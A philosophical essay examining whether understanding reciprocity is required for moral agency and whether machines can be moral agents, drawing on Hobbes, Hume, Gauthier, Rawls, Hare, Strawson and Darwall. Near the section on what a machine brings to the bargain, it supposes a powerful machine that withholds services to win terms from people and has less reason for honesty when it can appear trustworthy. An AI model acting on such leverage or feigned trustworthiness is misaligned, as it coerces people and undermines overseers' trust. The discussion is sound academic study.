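# Reciprocity as a Precondition for Morality, and Whether Machines Without It Can Be Moral Agents

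## The argument and its terms

A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for it. Ordinary adult humans are the uncontroversial case. Philosophers disagree about young children, other animals, corporations and machines, and much of the disagreement concerns which capacities a being needs before moral terms apply to what it does. One proposal is that it needs to understand reciprocity, the give and take in which people return help for help and harm for harm and expect the same of others. An argument about machines builds on that proposal. Machines, it runs, operate at or even below the level of instinct; nothing at that level can grasp reciprocity; so machines cannot be moral agents. Set out more carefully:

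1. A being is a moral agent only if it understands reciprocity, that is, only if it grasps that the claims it makes on others are claims they can make on it.
2. A being understands reciprocity only if it has reached a certain level of cognition.
3. Some machines (on the bolder version, all existing machines) have not reached that level.
4. Therefore those machines are not moral agents.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no single author seems to have set out all of it. *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, by the computer scientist Pereira, comes closest to premises 1 and 2. He sees the problem of morality as how a group can secure a common advantage when each member is tempted to look after itself. He thinks solving it requires the cognitive capacities to imagine possible futures and choose among them, to work out in hindsight what one should have done, and to relate to others through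 empathy. But his subject is cooperation in general, and he would resist the argument's conclusion, because he regards moral rules as mechanisms that people could export to machines if they understood them well enough.

Writers who deny moral agency to machines more often argue from consciousness than from reciprocity. *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, by the philosopher Jen Semler (2025), lists several of them, including Himma, who holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they feel nothing. The argument from reciprocity is separate, because it would apply even to a machine that had feelings but never grasped what others could ask of it.

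### What the premises commit one to

Premises 1 and 2 each state a necessary condition. If moral agency requires understanding, and understanding requires a certain level of cognition, then anything below that level is not a moral agent. The inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

A sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself, and the premises do not make a high level of cognition, or even a full understanding of reciprocity, sufficient for moral agency. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* gives the two traditional requirements, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, and a being might have the knowledge without the freedom. Semler makes a similar point about toddlers, who are agents because they act on purpose but are not yet moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Showing that a machine is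 very clever would therefore remove one objection to calling it a moral agent, but would not show that it is one.

Critics object to different parts of the argument. Those who follow Darwin in tracing morality to social instincts (inherited dispositions to seek company, feel for others and care for them) deny premise 1, at least if it means that morality starts with understanding. Semler's own account also gives a reason to doubt premise 1, because the four capacities she says moral agency needs (intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) do not include reciprocity. A defender can reply that moral understanding requires seeing that others have claims too, but that reply needs an argument.

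Premise 2 assumes a threshold, but Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, gives a reason to doubt that one exists. He thinks dogs have a sense of right and wrong suited to their limited abilities, and he treats children as a distinct kind of moral agent whose responsibilities grow continuously from infancy to the teenage years. If the understanding of reciprocity also develops by degrees, then "has not reached the level" may have no sharp meaning for a machine that partly understands it.

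Most defenders of machine morality would attack premise 3. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, requires three things of a robot: significant autonomy from its programmers and operators, behaviour that one can explain only by ascribing to the robot some intention to do good or harm, and behaviour that shows an understanding of responsibility to some other moral agent. The third requirement is close to premise 1. Sullins nevertheless concludes that robots can qualify in certain circumstances, because he looks for understanding that shows in behaviour. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, is more guarded. He thinks it possible that robots will someday act from ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them, at least in limited situations.

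Bryson raises a further objection, to the project itself, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*. She argues that we cannot discover whether AI should have moral agency, because societies build both their machines and their ethical systems and must decide what place the machines get. If she is right, someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 as facts about minds must still ask whether a society ought to draw its line there.

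### Agents and patients

The definition of moral agent at the start of this section requires both competence in moral matters and responsibility, which some philosophers keep apart. Semler compares several accounts, including Haksar's and Watson's. Haksar defines moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and adds that they have duties and are open to praise and blame. Watson defines them as those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters, and adds autonomy and answerability to others. Semler points out that an agent can have some of these features without the others. For example, a program might divide scarce hospital beds more fairly than any committee. It would be competent in a moral matter, but people would hold the hospital responsible for its errors. Under the definition used here, the program would not be a moral agent because it would lack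 responsibility.

A moral patient is a being to whom others can owe something, whether or not it owes anything itself. Newborn babies are the standard example, since people think it wrong to hurt them but don't blame them for what they do. A baby fails the condition in premise 1 as completely as any machine does, so failing it cannot by itself show that a being is owed nothing. That conclusion requires the separate and much more contested claim that duties are owed only to those who can have duties in return.

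The distinction between moral agents and moral patients also applies to machines. Hall imagines a machine with the mental level of a dog, which shows a dog's devotion and gives every sign of pain when someone hurts it. He asks whether beating it would be cruel or would be "nothing more than banging pieces of metal together". His question is whether the machine is a patient, and the argument from reciprocity could be sound without settling that. Conversely, if Semler is right that a being without any consciousness could be a moral agent, there could be agents that nobody can hurt, and it is unclear what, if anything, one would owe them.

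### Three things called reciprocity

Reciprocal behaviour is returning benefit for benefit, or harm for harm, whatever produces the behaviour. Suppose Ana takes in parcels for her neighbour Ben, and Ben takes in hers in return. Ben may be grateful, or he may have fallen into a habit, but his behaviour is reciprocal either way. A parcel locker with the rule "accept deliveries for any flat that has accepted one for you" would also behave reciprocally. Pereira's research uses agents of roughly this kind, computer programs that consist of rules for what to do in a given situation, to study when cooperation spreads and lasts in a population.

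Suppose Ben asks Ana to keep a large box in her hallway for a week, and realises that she could ask the same of him. If "I'm away and there's no one else" is a good enough reason when he gives it, it is good enough when she does. Ben understands reciprocity because he sees that she can make the same claims on him that he makes on her. He could understand this and still always have an excuse when her turn comes. His case and the locker's show that the understanding and the behaviour can each exist without the other.

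Suppose Ben leaves Ana's parcel out in the rain. She can ask him why, and he owes her an answer. If she had left his out, she would owe him one. This relation is mutual accountability, in which each party may demand a justification from the other and must give one when asked. Understanding reciprocity is not enough, because each party must also have the standing to ask. If Ben were Ana's landlord and could question her about the hallway without having to explain himself, both might understand reciprocity, but only Ana would be accountable to the other.

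Premise 1 is about understanding reciprocity. If it required only reciprocal behaviour, it would be far too easy to satisfy, since the locker would meet it. Requiring mutual accountability instead of understanding would make the premise harder to satisfy and raise the question of whether anyone would accept a demand for justification from a machine.

### Levels of cognition

Levels of cognition rank minds by what they can do. *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's book *The Emotion Machine*, divides mental activity into six levels, each built on the one before. It illustrates them with a woman called Joan, who is crossing a street on her way to a meeting when a car comes at her.

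| Level | What the mind does | Joan in the street |
|---|---|---|
| Instinctive reaction | Follows an inborn rule | Hears a sound and turns her head |
| Learned reaction | Follows a rule it has acquired | Reacts to an oncoming car as a danger |
| Deliberation | Predicts and compares the results of several actions | Weighs crossing against going back |
| Reflection | Examines its own recent thinking | Reconsiders her hasty decision |
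| Self-reflection | Uses a model of itself | Judges herself reckless, given her bad knee |
| Self-conscious reflection | Measures itself against its values and other people's | Wonders what her friends would have thought of her |

The lowest two levels use what Minsky calls If–Do rules, such as "if a light is too bright, turn your face away". Deliberation needs rules with a third part, a prediction of the action's result. For example, if Joan is in the street and goes back, then she arrives a little later; if she crosses, then she arrives earlier but may be injured. With such rules she can imagine the result of an action before risking it, and she can plan by linking several rules together.

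One of Minsky's examples of such planning is an exchange. If I ask Charles for a lift and he refuses, I will offer him a reward, and that will probably change his mind. A deliberating mind can produce this reciprocal behaviour through prediction alone. The planner treats Charles's wishes as facts to work around, and the plan does not include the thought that Charles could ask for a lift too. That thought seems to require a model of oneself as one person among others and some idea of how one's conduct looks to them. Minsky places the first at the self-reflective level and the second at the top level, where Joan imagines her friends saying that she showed too little care for them as well as for herself. Premise 2 would therefore set its threshold at the fifth or sixth of his levels, though this is an inference, since Minsky's chapter is about how minds solve problems.

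The ladder can give the argument only limited support. Minsky has an imaginary psychologist object that the levels run into one another, and he agrees. He thinks drawing exact borders between them would be as futile as drawing them between the seven seas. This weakens premise 2 less than it may seem to, because a blurred border can still have clear cases on both sides. A more serious worry is that Minsky was describing the layers of a human mind, not offering a scale for ranking unlike minds, and a machine may not have acquired its abilities in the human order.

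### Two readings of "below an instinctual level"

Instinct is an inherited disposition to respond or to want in a certain way without reasoning. Minsky's bottom level likewise contains both simple reactions, such as turning towards a noise, and the machinery of bodily needs and primary emotions. The extract from the published book that Barnes & Noble carries gives anger, hunger, fear and thirst as examples. Calling a machine "below an instinctual level" can therefore mean that it lacks such reactions or that it lacks such needs and emotions.

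On the capability reading, the machine can do less than an animal that acts on instinct. Hall wrote in 2000 that existing robots were "often stupider than insects", referring to industrial machines that had poor senses and no common sense and worked only in carefully controlled surroundings. Such claims go out of date, and they depend on the task. Builder, a robot that Minsky and his students developed in a project dating from the 1960s, could build an arch from a heap of children's blocks after seeing a single example, which no insect can do, but it had almost no competence outside neat geometrical scenes.

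On the drive reading, the machine lacks the inherited social wants that move animals to seek company and care for their young, however well it reasons. Hall's essay contains this idea too. He argues that humans have an "ethical instinct", a propensity to learn and obey moral codes much as they learn the grammar of a language, and he warns that powerful machines built without a conscience would be "superhuman sociopaths". Such a machine would be far above instinct on the capability reading and below it on the drive reading. The opposite would be a toy robot that can only follow its owner from room to room and whine when left alone. It is less capable than a mouse, but it has something like a drive for company.

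Whether the toy's drive counts is a difficulty for the drive reading, because the drive came from a designer rather than from evolution. If only evolved drives count, no manufactured thing could have one, and premise 3 becomes true by definition. If built-in drives also count, engineers could in principle supply them, which is what Hall wants them to do.

The two readings also call for different arguments. On the capability reading, premise 3 is an empirical claim about particular machines at a particular time, and better machines could falsify it. On the drive reading, better reasoning would not falsify premise 3, but premise 2 becomes irrelevant because it concerns cognition. The argument would instead need the claim that nothing can understand reciprocity without social drives. Psychopaths are a hard case for that claim. Semler describes them as good at representing what others think and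 feel, but poor at sharing those feelings. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola concludes from such cases that shared feeling is necessary for moral agency. Semler answers that psychopaths may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly while lacking the motivation to act on them, which would make them bad moral agents, but moral agents nonetheless. If she is right, lacking a social drive removes the motive to act morally but not necessarily the understanding of morality.

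The same difference underlies a dispute over Hall's essay. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Voss argues that the essay, among other faults, gives a mistaken account of the ethical instinct and overlooks how much morality depends on high-level intelligence and consciousness. Voss thinks a machine becomes a candidate for morality by rising far enough above instinct, whereas Hall thinks it needs a counterpart of an instinct that humans already have. If someone defends premise 2 with Voss's emphasis on intelligence, and then defends premise 3 by pointing out that machines have no social drives, they have changed the meaning of "below" between the premises, and the conclusion no longer follows.

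## The view that morality is a bargain among beings who can return benefits and harms

To support Premise 1, we need a reason why a being that cannot understand reciprocity should fall outside morality. Contractarians, the philosophers who treat morality as an agreement, offer one. They hold that moral rules are terms of cooperation. Keeping a promise or leaving someone's property alone often means giving something up, but people are compensated when others do the same. If everyone at a bus stop queues, each person gives up the chance to push in but doesn't have to fight for a seat. If nobody else queues, the one person who does gets on last, and few people would say that she ought to queue. On this view, rules like this bind only those who can keep them and who gain when others keep them.

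The view's main attraction is that it explains why anyone should care about moral rules without assuming that people are naturally kind. Moore says of its best-known modern version that self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so if moral rules further our interests, it is not hard to explain why we would act on them.

### From Epicurus's compacts to Hume's powerless creatures

Epicurus, in *Principal Doctrines*, defines natural justice as a compact people make to prevent one another from doing injury. He infers that there is neither justice nor injustice among animals that cannot make such agreements. On this view, a wolf that kills a sheep does it no injustice, because wolves and sheep have no agreement.

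Epicurus then says the same of tribes that are unable or unwilling to make agreements, which makes him harder to use in support of premise 1. An unwilling tribe is intelligent enough to make agreements. If it too stands outside justice, then justice for Epicurus depends on whether a compact exists, and the ability to make one is necessary but not enough. Asmis (2024), in *The Social Contract in Epicureanism*, reports disagreement about his basic conception of justice and about how compacts relate to just laws and to justice as a virtue.

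As Davis (2017) explains in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, Thomas Hobbes imagines people without a government who are equal enough that the weaker can kill the stronger by using a weapon or joining forces. Each has a right to anything that helps him survive, including other people's bodies, so nobody is safe and nothing counts as unjust. Hobbes's solution is a bargain in which each person gives up this right when others do, and keeps only "so much liberty against other men as he would allow other men against himself".

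That condition is very close to the understanding of reciprocity in premise 1, because to accept it I have to see that you will keep against me any liberty I keep against you. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes also writes that nobody can make a covenant with an animal, because an animal does not understand speech and so can neither accept nor transfer a right. He adds that children and "madmen" are neither just nor unjust, since they never had the power to make a covenant or to understand its consequences. This is premise 1 with covenants in place of reciprocity, and it is probably the clearest statement of it in the contractarian tradition.

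Hobbes relied on rough equality to give people a reason to bargain. David Hume asked what happens without it. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". They would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Hume thinks kindness should restrain us, but that justice would not apply because we would not have a society with them.

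Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that this condition was new, since Hume's earlier *Treatise* had required only that goods be moderately scarce and people moderately selfish. She also stresses that the powerless creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. Presumably they resent it because they see that their masters would never accept the same treatment. If so, they understand reciprocity but lack power.

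The tradition therefore sets two conditions for being a party to the bargain. A party must be able to make and keep agreements, which rules out Epicurus's animals, and must be strong enough that others need its agreement, which rules out Hume's creatures. Only the first condition supports premise 1. The second is also easy to abuse, because people who want to exploit others have a motive to think them weak. Hume remarks that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine that Indians were in the position of these creatures, and Baier argues that Hume also had the relation of men to women in mind.

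### When keeping the bargain pays

Hobbes raises a problem for this bargain through a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that it may be rational to make an agreement, but asks why anyone should keep it once the other side has done its part. Davis gives the example of two farmers, George and Selma, whose crops ripen at different times. George helps Selma with her harvest, and she promises to help with his. Once her crop is in, she has nothing more to gain from George this year. Hobbes's main answer is a state that punishes people who break agreements. That may secure Selma's help, but she would be acting out of fear of the police, which is a weak account of morality.

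In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tries to answer the Foole without relying on enforcement. He compares two kinds of person. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever she expects to serve her own interests best. A constrained maximiser has the same interests but will do her part in a joint plan, even where cheating would benefit her more, on two conditions. The plan must give her more than she would get if everyone acted separately, and roughly what a fair bargain would give her. She must also expect to gain after allowing for the chance that others will cheat. Among known cheats, she looks after her own interests like anyone else.

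Gauthier's constrained maximiser shows real restraint, because she cooperates even in a single meeting and even if her partner has already kept their side of the bargain. By contrast, a tit-for-tat player, who copies the other side's last move, cooperates because there will be another round.

Gauthier argues that being a constrained maximiser is advantageous because people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly. The central step, as Koons (1994) puts it, is that people are more likely to take me for a constrained maximiser if I really am one. People who are taken for cheats lose the chance to cooperate.

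Gauthier turns this into an inequality. Put the possible results on a scale on which being cheated is worth 0 and cheating an honest partner is worth 1. Let *n* be the value of not cooperating and *c* the value of cooperating, so that *n* is less than *c* and both lie between 0 and 1. Three probabilities matter:

- *r* is the chance that the next person one meets is a constrained maximiser.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
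- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to spot it and be cheated.

Everyone starts from *n*, the value of no deal. A constrained maximiser gains *c* − *n* whenever she meets another and they recognise each other, and loses *n* whenever someone cheats her:

constrained: *n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − *n* whenever he meets a constrained one and fools her:

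straightforward: *n* + *rq*(1 − *n*)

Rearranging shows that constraint pays only if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*/[*r*(*c* − *n*)]

The left side measures how well people read one another. The first term on the right measures the temptation to cheat, as the gain from cheating divided by the gain from cooperating. Cheating an honest partner always brings a larger gain than cooperating with one, so this term is always greater than 1. The second term measures the danger from cheats, which grows as honest people become rarer. If nobody could tell honest people from cheats, *p* would equal *q* and constraint would never be to anyone's advantage, even if everyone else were honest.

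Two traders meet once to swap sealed boxes. Each brings goods worth £10 to herself and £20 to the other. If both boxes are full, each trader leaves with goods worth £20 to her. If one hands over an empty box and receives a full one, she ends up with £30 worth and the other with nothing. If they don't trade, each keeps her £10 worth. These outcomes are evenly spaced, as Gauthier assumes for illustration, so the inequality simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

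| Share of constrained traders (*r*) | *p* | *q* | *p*/*q* | Needed | Constrained trader expects | Cheat expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | £13 | £12 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | £12 | £14 |
| 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | £10 | £10.80 |

In the first row, honesty earns £1 more per meeting than cheating. This advantage disappears if cheats become twice as good at passing for honest (second row) or if honest traders fall to a fifth of the population (third row).

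Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, points out that Gauthier proves only that constraint is better if people can read one another well enough and enough of them are constrained. Gauthier then speculates informally that these conditions hold in real life. Sugden thinks the argument is strained because it mixes perfectly rational players of an abstract game with guesses about real people. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the reasoning fits one rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation takes the share of constrained people as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, that share depends on their choices.

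A further gap matters more for premise 1. Gauthier's arithmetic shows that constraint can be profitable, but not that only beings with understanding are capable of it. Reaching the bargain does take a good deal of understanding. As Sugden explains, someone who cooperates in Gauthier's sense sees her action as her part in a joint plan, and if the parties never actually agreed to the plan, she has to work out what they would have agreed. She can do that only by treating them as reasoners like herself, who will not accept terms that she would refuse in their place. But the traders' profits depend on their dispositions, not on how they acquired them. A trader born with the habit of dealing honestly with honest-looking people would also expect £13. Gauthier himself compares the stability of his constrained population with that of the biologist Robert Trivers's reciprocal altruists, whose cooperation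 has a genetic basis. A defender of premise 1 therefore has to add that a moral agent must be able to see why the terms are fair, and accept them for that reason.

### Rawls on those who can give justice

John Rawls builds that addition into his theory. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he too treats principles of justice as the object of an agreement. But his parties choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing how strong, talented or rich they are, so nobody can use power to get better terms. In section 77 he says we owe equal justice to moral persons, who can have a conception of their own good, expressed in a plan of life, and a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. Rawls says that when we give justice to those who can give it in return, we fulfil the principle of reciprocity "at the highest level".

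Rawls bases claims to justice on the ability to return justice, not the ability to return harm. Hume's creatures are rational, and if they could also keep fair terms, Rawls's theory would give them full claims to justice, even if they could do little when others refused to honor those claims.

In his account of how people acquire a sense of justice, Rawls describes the considerable demands it makes on a mind. A person must recognise that others see things differently and have their own wants, plans and motives, and must learn to infer these from people's words, actions and facial expressions. The person must then be able to imagine being in another's place and work out what to do there. Governing one's own conduct accordingly is a further achievement, since a skilled swindler can do everything up to that point. Someone with a full sense of justice also cares about the principles themselves,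 not just the approval of the people who taught them.

These demands support premise 2, because a being that could only follow fixed rules or repeat what had worked before could not meet them. Section 77 also helps with Hall's worry that moral understanding develops by degrees. Rawls compares moral personality to the property of lying inside a circle. Some points inside the circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Similarly, people may differ greatly in how well they reason about justice and still all count fully as moral persons. The comparison shows that a threshold is compatible with differences of degree, but it does not establish where the threshold lies, which is the difficult question for a machine near it. Rawls could leave this vague because he assumed that nearly all human beings easily meet the minimum.

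Rawls holds that the capacity for a sense of justice is sufficient for being owed equal justice, but he leaves open whether it is necessary. He doubts that we owe strict justice to creatures without this capacity, but he thinks cruelty to animals is wrong and that their capacity for pleasure and pain gives us duties of compassion. He therefore does not say in section 77 that we owe nothing to beings incapable of reciprocity, although some people cite it for that claim.

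### Infants, disabled people and animals

Gauthier draws the harsh conclusion that his own theory, which bases morality on mutual benefit, excludes animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. Others do not expect to gain from restraining their own behavior towards them. To most readers, this exclusion looks like a refutation of the theory.

Philosophers call the general form of the objection the argument from marginal cases. Some humans, including infants and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, also lack whichever capacity supposedly gives humans their moral standing and is absent in all animals, such as the ability to make agreements. We owe those humans a great deal, so the capacity cannot decide whether we owe a being anything. Rawls can include most infants because he counts a potential that normally develops in time, but he concedes that people who permanently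 lack moral personality may present a difficulty.

Allen Buchanan's *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) distinguishes two kinds of theory. Theories of justice as reciprocity grant rights only to those who contribute, or at least could contribute, to the benefits of cooperation. Subject-centred theories base a person's most basic rights on facts about her that have nothing to do with what she can offer or threaten, such as her needs. For example, a woman's disability might mean that she will never work or make an agreement, but she enjoys music and is frightened of being left alone. On a theory of reciprocity, her carers may be generous to her, but they do her no injustice if they stop. On a subject-centred theory, her fear and enjoyment are reasons of justice for them to continue.

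Buchanan also argues that the ability to contribute depends on the scheme of cooperation. Someone who cannot learn to read may be a full contributor in a farming village but contribute little in an economy based on office work. Whoever shapes the scheme therefore helps to decide who can contribute, and we cannot use a rule that rewards contributors to judge whether the choice of scheme was fair. This seems to me the more damaging of his two points, because it applies even to people whom contractarians had assumed the bargain included.

 

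Contractarians have tried to include humans who cannot return benefits and harms. Peter Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue* (1992), argues that rational contractors would give rights to every human being, because a society that tested people for rationality before protecting them would be dangerous and unstable. That probably gets the right result for infants and disabled people, but the reason is strange, because it protects them for the sake of what might happen to everyone else if we stopped.

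A better reply separates the people who make the rules from the people whom the rules protect. Baier argues against Hume that children do not legislate but can still hold rights under the laws that adults agree on, and benefit from those laws. Reciprocity would then determine who has duties, but not to whom they are owed. Premise 1 would still hold, because it is only about who has duties.

The reply answers the objection but raises another problem. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to keep their building's stairs clear so that the toddler on the second floor does not trip, and Ben then leaves his bicycle there. If he wrongs only Ana, by breaking their agreement, then the toddler has the same moral status as a listed building, which people also protect by agreement. If he also wrongs the toddler, it must be because the toddler can fall and be hurt, and that reason would exist without any agreement.

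Most people will say that he wrongs the toddler. If he does, at least one duty does not come from the bargain, and it is no longer obvious that only bargainers can have it. Someone with a moderate intellectual disability might be unable to follow the terms of an agreement but still see that the bicycle could hurt the child. If leaving it there would be wrong of him, and others could fairly hold him responsible, he is a moral agent who could never have been party to a contract. A defender of premise 1 can answer that, to be a moral agent, he must at least understand that others could object to what he does, as he could object if they did it to him. That may be right, but it needs an argument that does not rest on his inability to bargain.

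### What a machine could bring to the bargain

A hypothetical machine has all the understanding Rawls requires. It can describe each person's point of view, work out what terms they would accept, and explain why a proposal is unfair. But nothing that happens is good or bad for it, and it does not mind being switched off or shut out of future dealings. In Gauthier's calculation, every outcome has the same value for this machine, so it gains nothing from either honesty or cheating, and the threat of exclusion that keeps the traders honest does not affect its choices. On the self-interested version of the bargain, such a machine has no reason to keep any agreement and cannot be a party to one.

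On this view, the argument's conclusion about machines still follows, but for a different reason. The machine is excluded because it has no stake, so premise 2 is unnecessary, as it is on the drive reading of "below an instinctual level". Responsibility would fall on the people or companies who run the machine, since they do have something to lose.

Thomsen (2019), in the opinion piece *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence, Ethics for All*, argues that prudent self-interest binds any agent, human or artificial, with a certain minimum of cognitive ability and power to affect the world. In a finite world, he says, very destructive acts also harm whoever commits them, as nuclear war would, so any sufficiently rational agent has reason to avoid them. But he allows that this holds only for an actor that cares about something durable, so his argument gives no reason for restraint to a machine without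 such a stake.

Whether a real machine has a stake depends on what counts as a stake. In the theory of choice that Gauthier uses, utility measures preference and does not require feelings. A delivery robot that consistently chooses whatever gets more parcels delivered has preferences in this thin sense, and a city that banned it from the pavements would frustrate them. Someone who thinks only a being with a welfare can gain or lose will say the robot has lost nothing. Contractarians rarely had to choose between these readings, because humans have both preferences and a welfare. Buchanan's point about schemes of cooperation also applies here, because designers decide what a machine will pursue and so have a large part in deciding whether it could ever be a party to the bargain.

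Now suppose a machine does have goals, and can also withhold services that people depend on or damage things they value. It would meet Hume's condition in substance, whether or not it felt any resentment, because people would be worse off if they mistreated it. They would therefore have reason to offer it terms. If it could understand and keep those terms, and would lose by being shut out, the bargain view gives no reason to deny that it is a moral agent. It could break its word, and others could hold it to account by refusing to deal with it.

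Too much power would weaken a machine's reason to cooperate honestly. In Plato's *Republic*, as Davis recounts, Glaucon says that people agree to be just because they can neither wrong others with impunity nor protect themselves from being wronged, and that someone who could do wrong freely would be mad to agree. Gauthier's inequality supports the same conclusion. Suppose one of the box traders is a machine that can make £18 without any deal, instead of £10, with its other results unchanged. If half the other traders are constrained, the ratio *p*/*q* needed to make honesty worthwhile for the machine rises from 3 to 15. Cooperation would add only £2 to what it could make alone, so a small chance of cheating successfully, or of being cheated, outweighs that gain. Honesty might still be worthwhile if the machine were easier to read than a person, for example because others could inspect how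 it makes its decisions. It would have less reason to be honest if it were good at appearing trustworthy.

The bargain view also has an odd consequence for what people would owe to machines. A powerful machine that felt nothing could have a claim to fair terms, because others would need its cooperation. Hall's dog-like machine might be in pain when its owner beats it, but it would have no claim in justice, because it could neither give him anything he needed nor harm him in return.

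## The view that morality is mutual accountability

Some philosophers think the reciprocity that morality needs is mutual accountability. On this view, someone with nothing to trade has as much right to an answer when wronged as anyone else. The bargain view holds that people belong to morality because others gain by dealing with them and lose by provoking them, but these philosophers think that misdescribes what people do when they complain of a wrong. Suppose Ana lends Ben a ladder and he brings it back broken without a word. She may decide never to lend him anything again, which is the bargainer's remedy. But she may also ask him what happened, and she would expect an answer even if she were moving away the next day and had nothing more to gain from him.

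### Changing places in imagination

The best-known expression of the idea is the Golden Rule, which in Luke's gospel is to treat others as you would want them to treat you. Taken literally, the rule is flawed because people want different things. If Ben enjoys hearing music through the wall at midnight, the rule seems to allow him to play his own at that hour, even though his neighbor Ana gets up at five.

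The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare turned the rule into a test. He held that someone who says "I ought to do this" is prescribing the action for every case of the same general kind, whoever is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* recounts his main example. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B says only "I will put A in prison", we may have no argument against him. If he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle about creditors and debtors that implies C should put him in prison too, which he is unlikely to accept.

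B might also hold back for fear that C would follow his example. That would be a bargainer's reason, and *Hare on Universalizability* points out that it plays no part in Hare's argument. Even if C would never go to court, or B owes nobody anything, B must still be willing to say "let someone imprison me if I am ever in A's situation". The same test would apply to a master whose servants could never harm him.

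Hare's later work addresses the problem that people want different things. When Ben imagines being Ana, he must give her preferences the weight he would give his own, rather than imagine himself in her flat with his own taste for midnight music. This solves the problem, but most actions affect several people, so whoever applies the test must imagine being each of them and weigh all their preferences by strength. Hare accepted this and ended up with a form of utilitarianism. Many critics doubted that such a specific theory could follow from the meaning of "ought". The philosopher Zeno Vendler also questioned whether "I might have been Napoleon" describes a real possibility. The test may not require one, since imagining what it was like to be Napoleon seems to be enough.

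Hare did not think that the word "I" implies being human. He thought he could even consider being a stove or a tree, but said this would be pointless because he could not care what happened to him in that situation. So a being counts in Hare's test if it has preferences, but to apply the test it needs imagination and the ability to prescribe for everyone alike.

Someone who sincerely applies the test of imagining himself in another's place understands reciprocity in the sense of premise 1, but he can apply it alone. A conscientious colonial governor could apply it to each of his subjects and still punish any who questioned him, so the test does not make him accountable to anyone.

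### When people suspend resentment

P. F. Strawson started from the feelings people have when others treat them well or badly. *Freedom and Resentment* gives the example of someone whose hand is trodden on. It may hurt just as much whether the other person did it by accident while trying to help or out of contempt. But the victim will resent the contempt in a way that he would not resent the accident, because he wants a certain amount of goodwill from other people and the act shows that he did not get it. Strawson calls such responses, including gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, reactive attitudes. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* contrasts them with frustration, relief and disappointment, which people can feel about things that have no will. For example, a passenger in a broken lift is frustrated, but she will resent the caretaker if she learns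 that he stopped it for fun.

Strawson noticed that people give up resentment for two kinds of reason. The first kind, excuses, includes "he didn't realise" and "he was pushed". The offender is still someone from whom people can demand goodwill, but on this occasion he did not fail to show it. The second kind, which later writers call exemptions, includes "he's only a child" and "his mind has been systematically perverted". These reasons lead people to stop demanding goodwill, at least in the usual form, and to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude. People who take this attitude see the offender as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". They may pity, fear or even love him, but they can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

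People also demand goodwill toward others and from themselves. They resent injuries to themselves, are indignant about injuries to others, and feel guilt or obligation when they owe something. Strawson says that someone who felt strong resentment but was never indignant for anyone else would seem a kind of "moral solipsist". He includes a complete inability to feel guilt, remorse or obligation among his grounds for exemption. This comes close to premise 1, since a person who never felt the force of others' claims would fall outside the community in which people make them.

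Strawson's support for the argument has limits. The incapacity he describes might be a lack of feeling rather than limited cognition. He also says that people can take the objective attitude toward normal adults, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of a relationship. So treating someone or something as a thing to be managed does not show that it could not answer us.

### Why a demand presupposes someone who can answer it

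In *The Second-Person Standpoint*, Stephen Darwall tries to explain what a person must be like for such demands to make sense. *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall 2006), a shorter version, uses the example of a middle-aged woman whose parents keep urging her to eat her broccoli. She could try to persuade them that she would be happier making her own choices. That would appeal to their concern for her welfare, and it would fail if the broccoli really were better for her. Or she could tell them to stop, for the different reason that what she eats is for her to decide. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, because it would not exist unless she had the authority to address the demand to them.

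His argument leads from demands to the abilities of the person who receives them:

1. To hold someone responsible is to address a demand to her, if only in one's thoughts.
2. Whoever makes a demand assumes that she can accept it as legitimate and act on it for that reason.
3. She can do this only if she can make the same demand of herself and hold herself responsible for meeting it.
4. To do that, she must be able to see herself as one person among others and work out what they may demand of one another.

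Step 2 distinguishes a demand from a threat. A mugger only needs his victim to prefer losing her purse to being hurt. *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (Korsgaard, 2007) explains that someone who gives another person a second-personal reason expects him to recognise its force and impose it on himself, rather than obey out of fear. Step 3 explains why some people are exempt from blame. There may be excellent reasons for a two-year-old not to pull the cat's tail, but blaming her is inappropriate if she cannot see them or cannot act on them.

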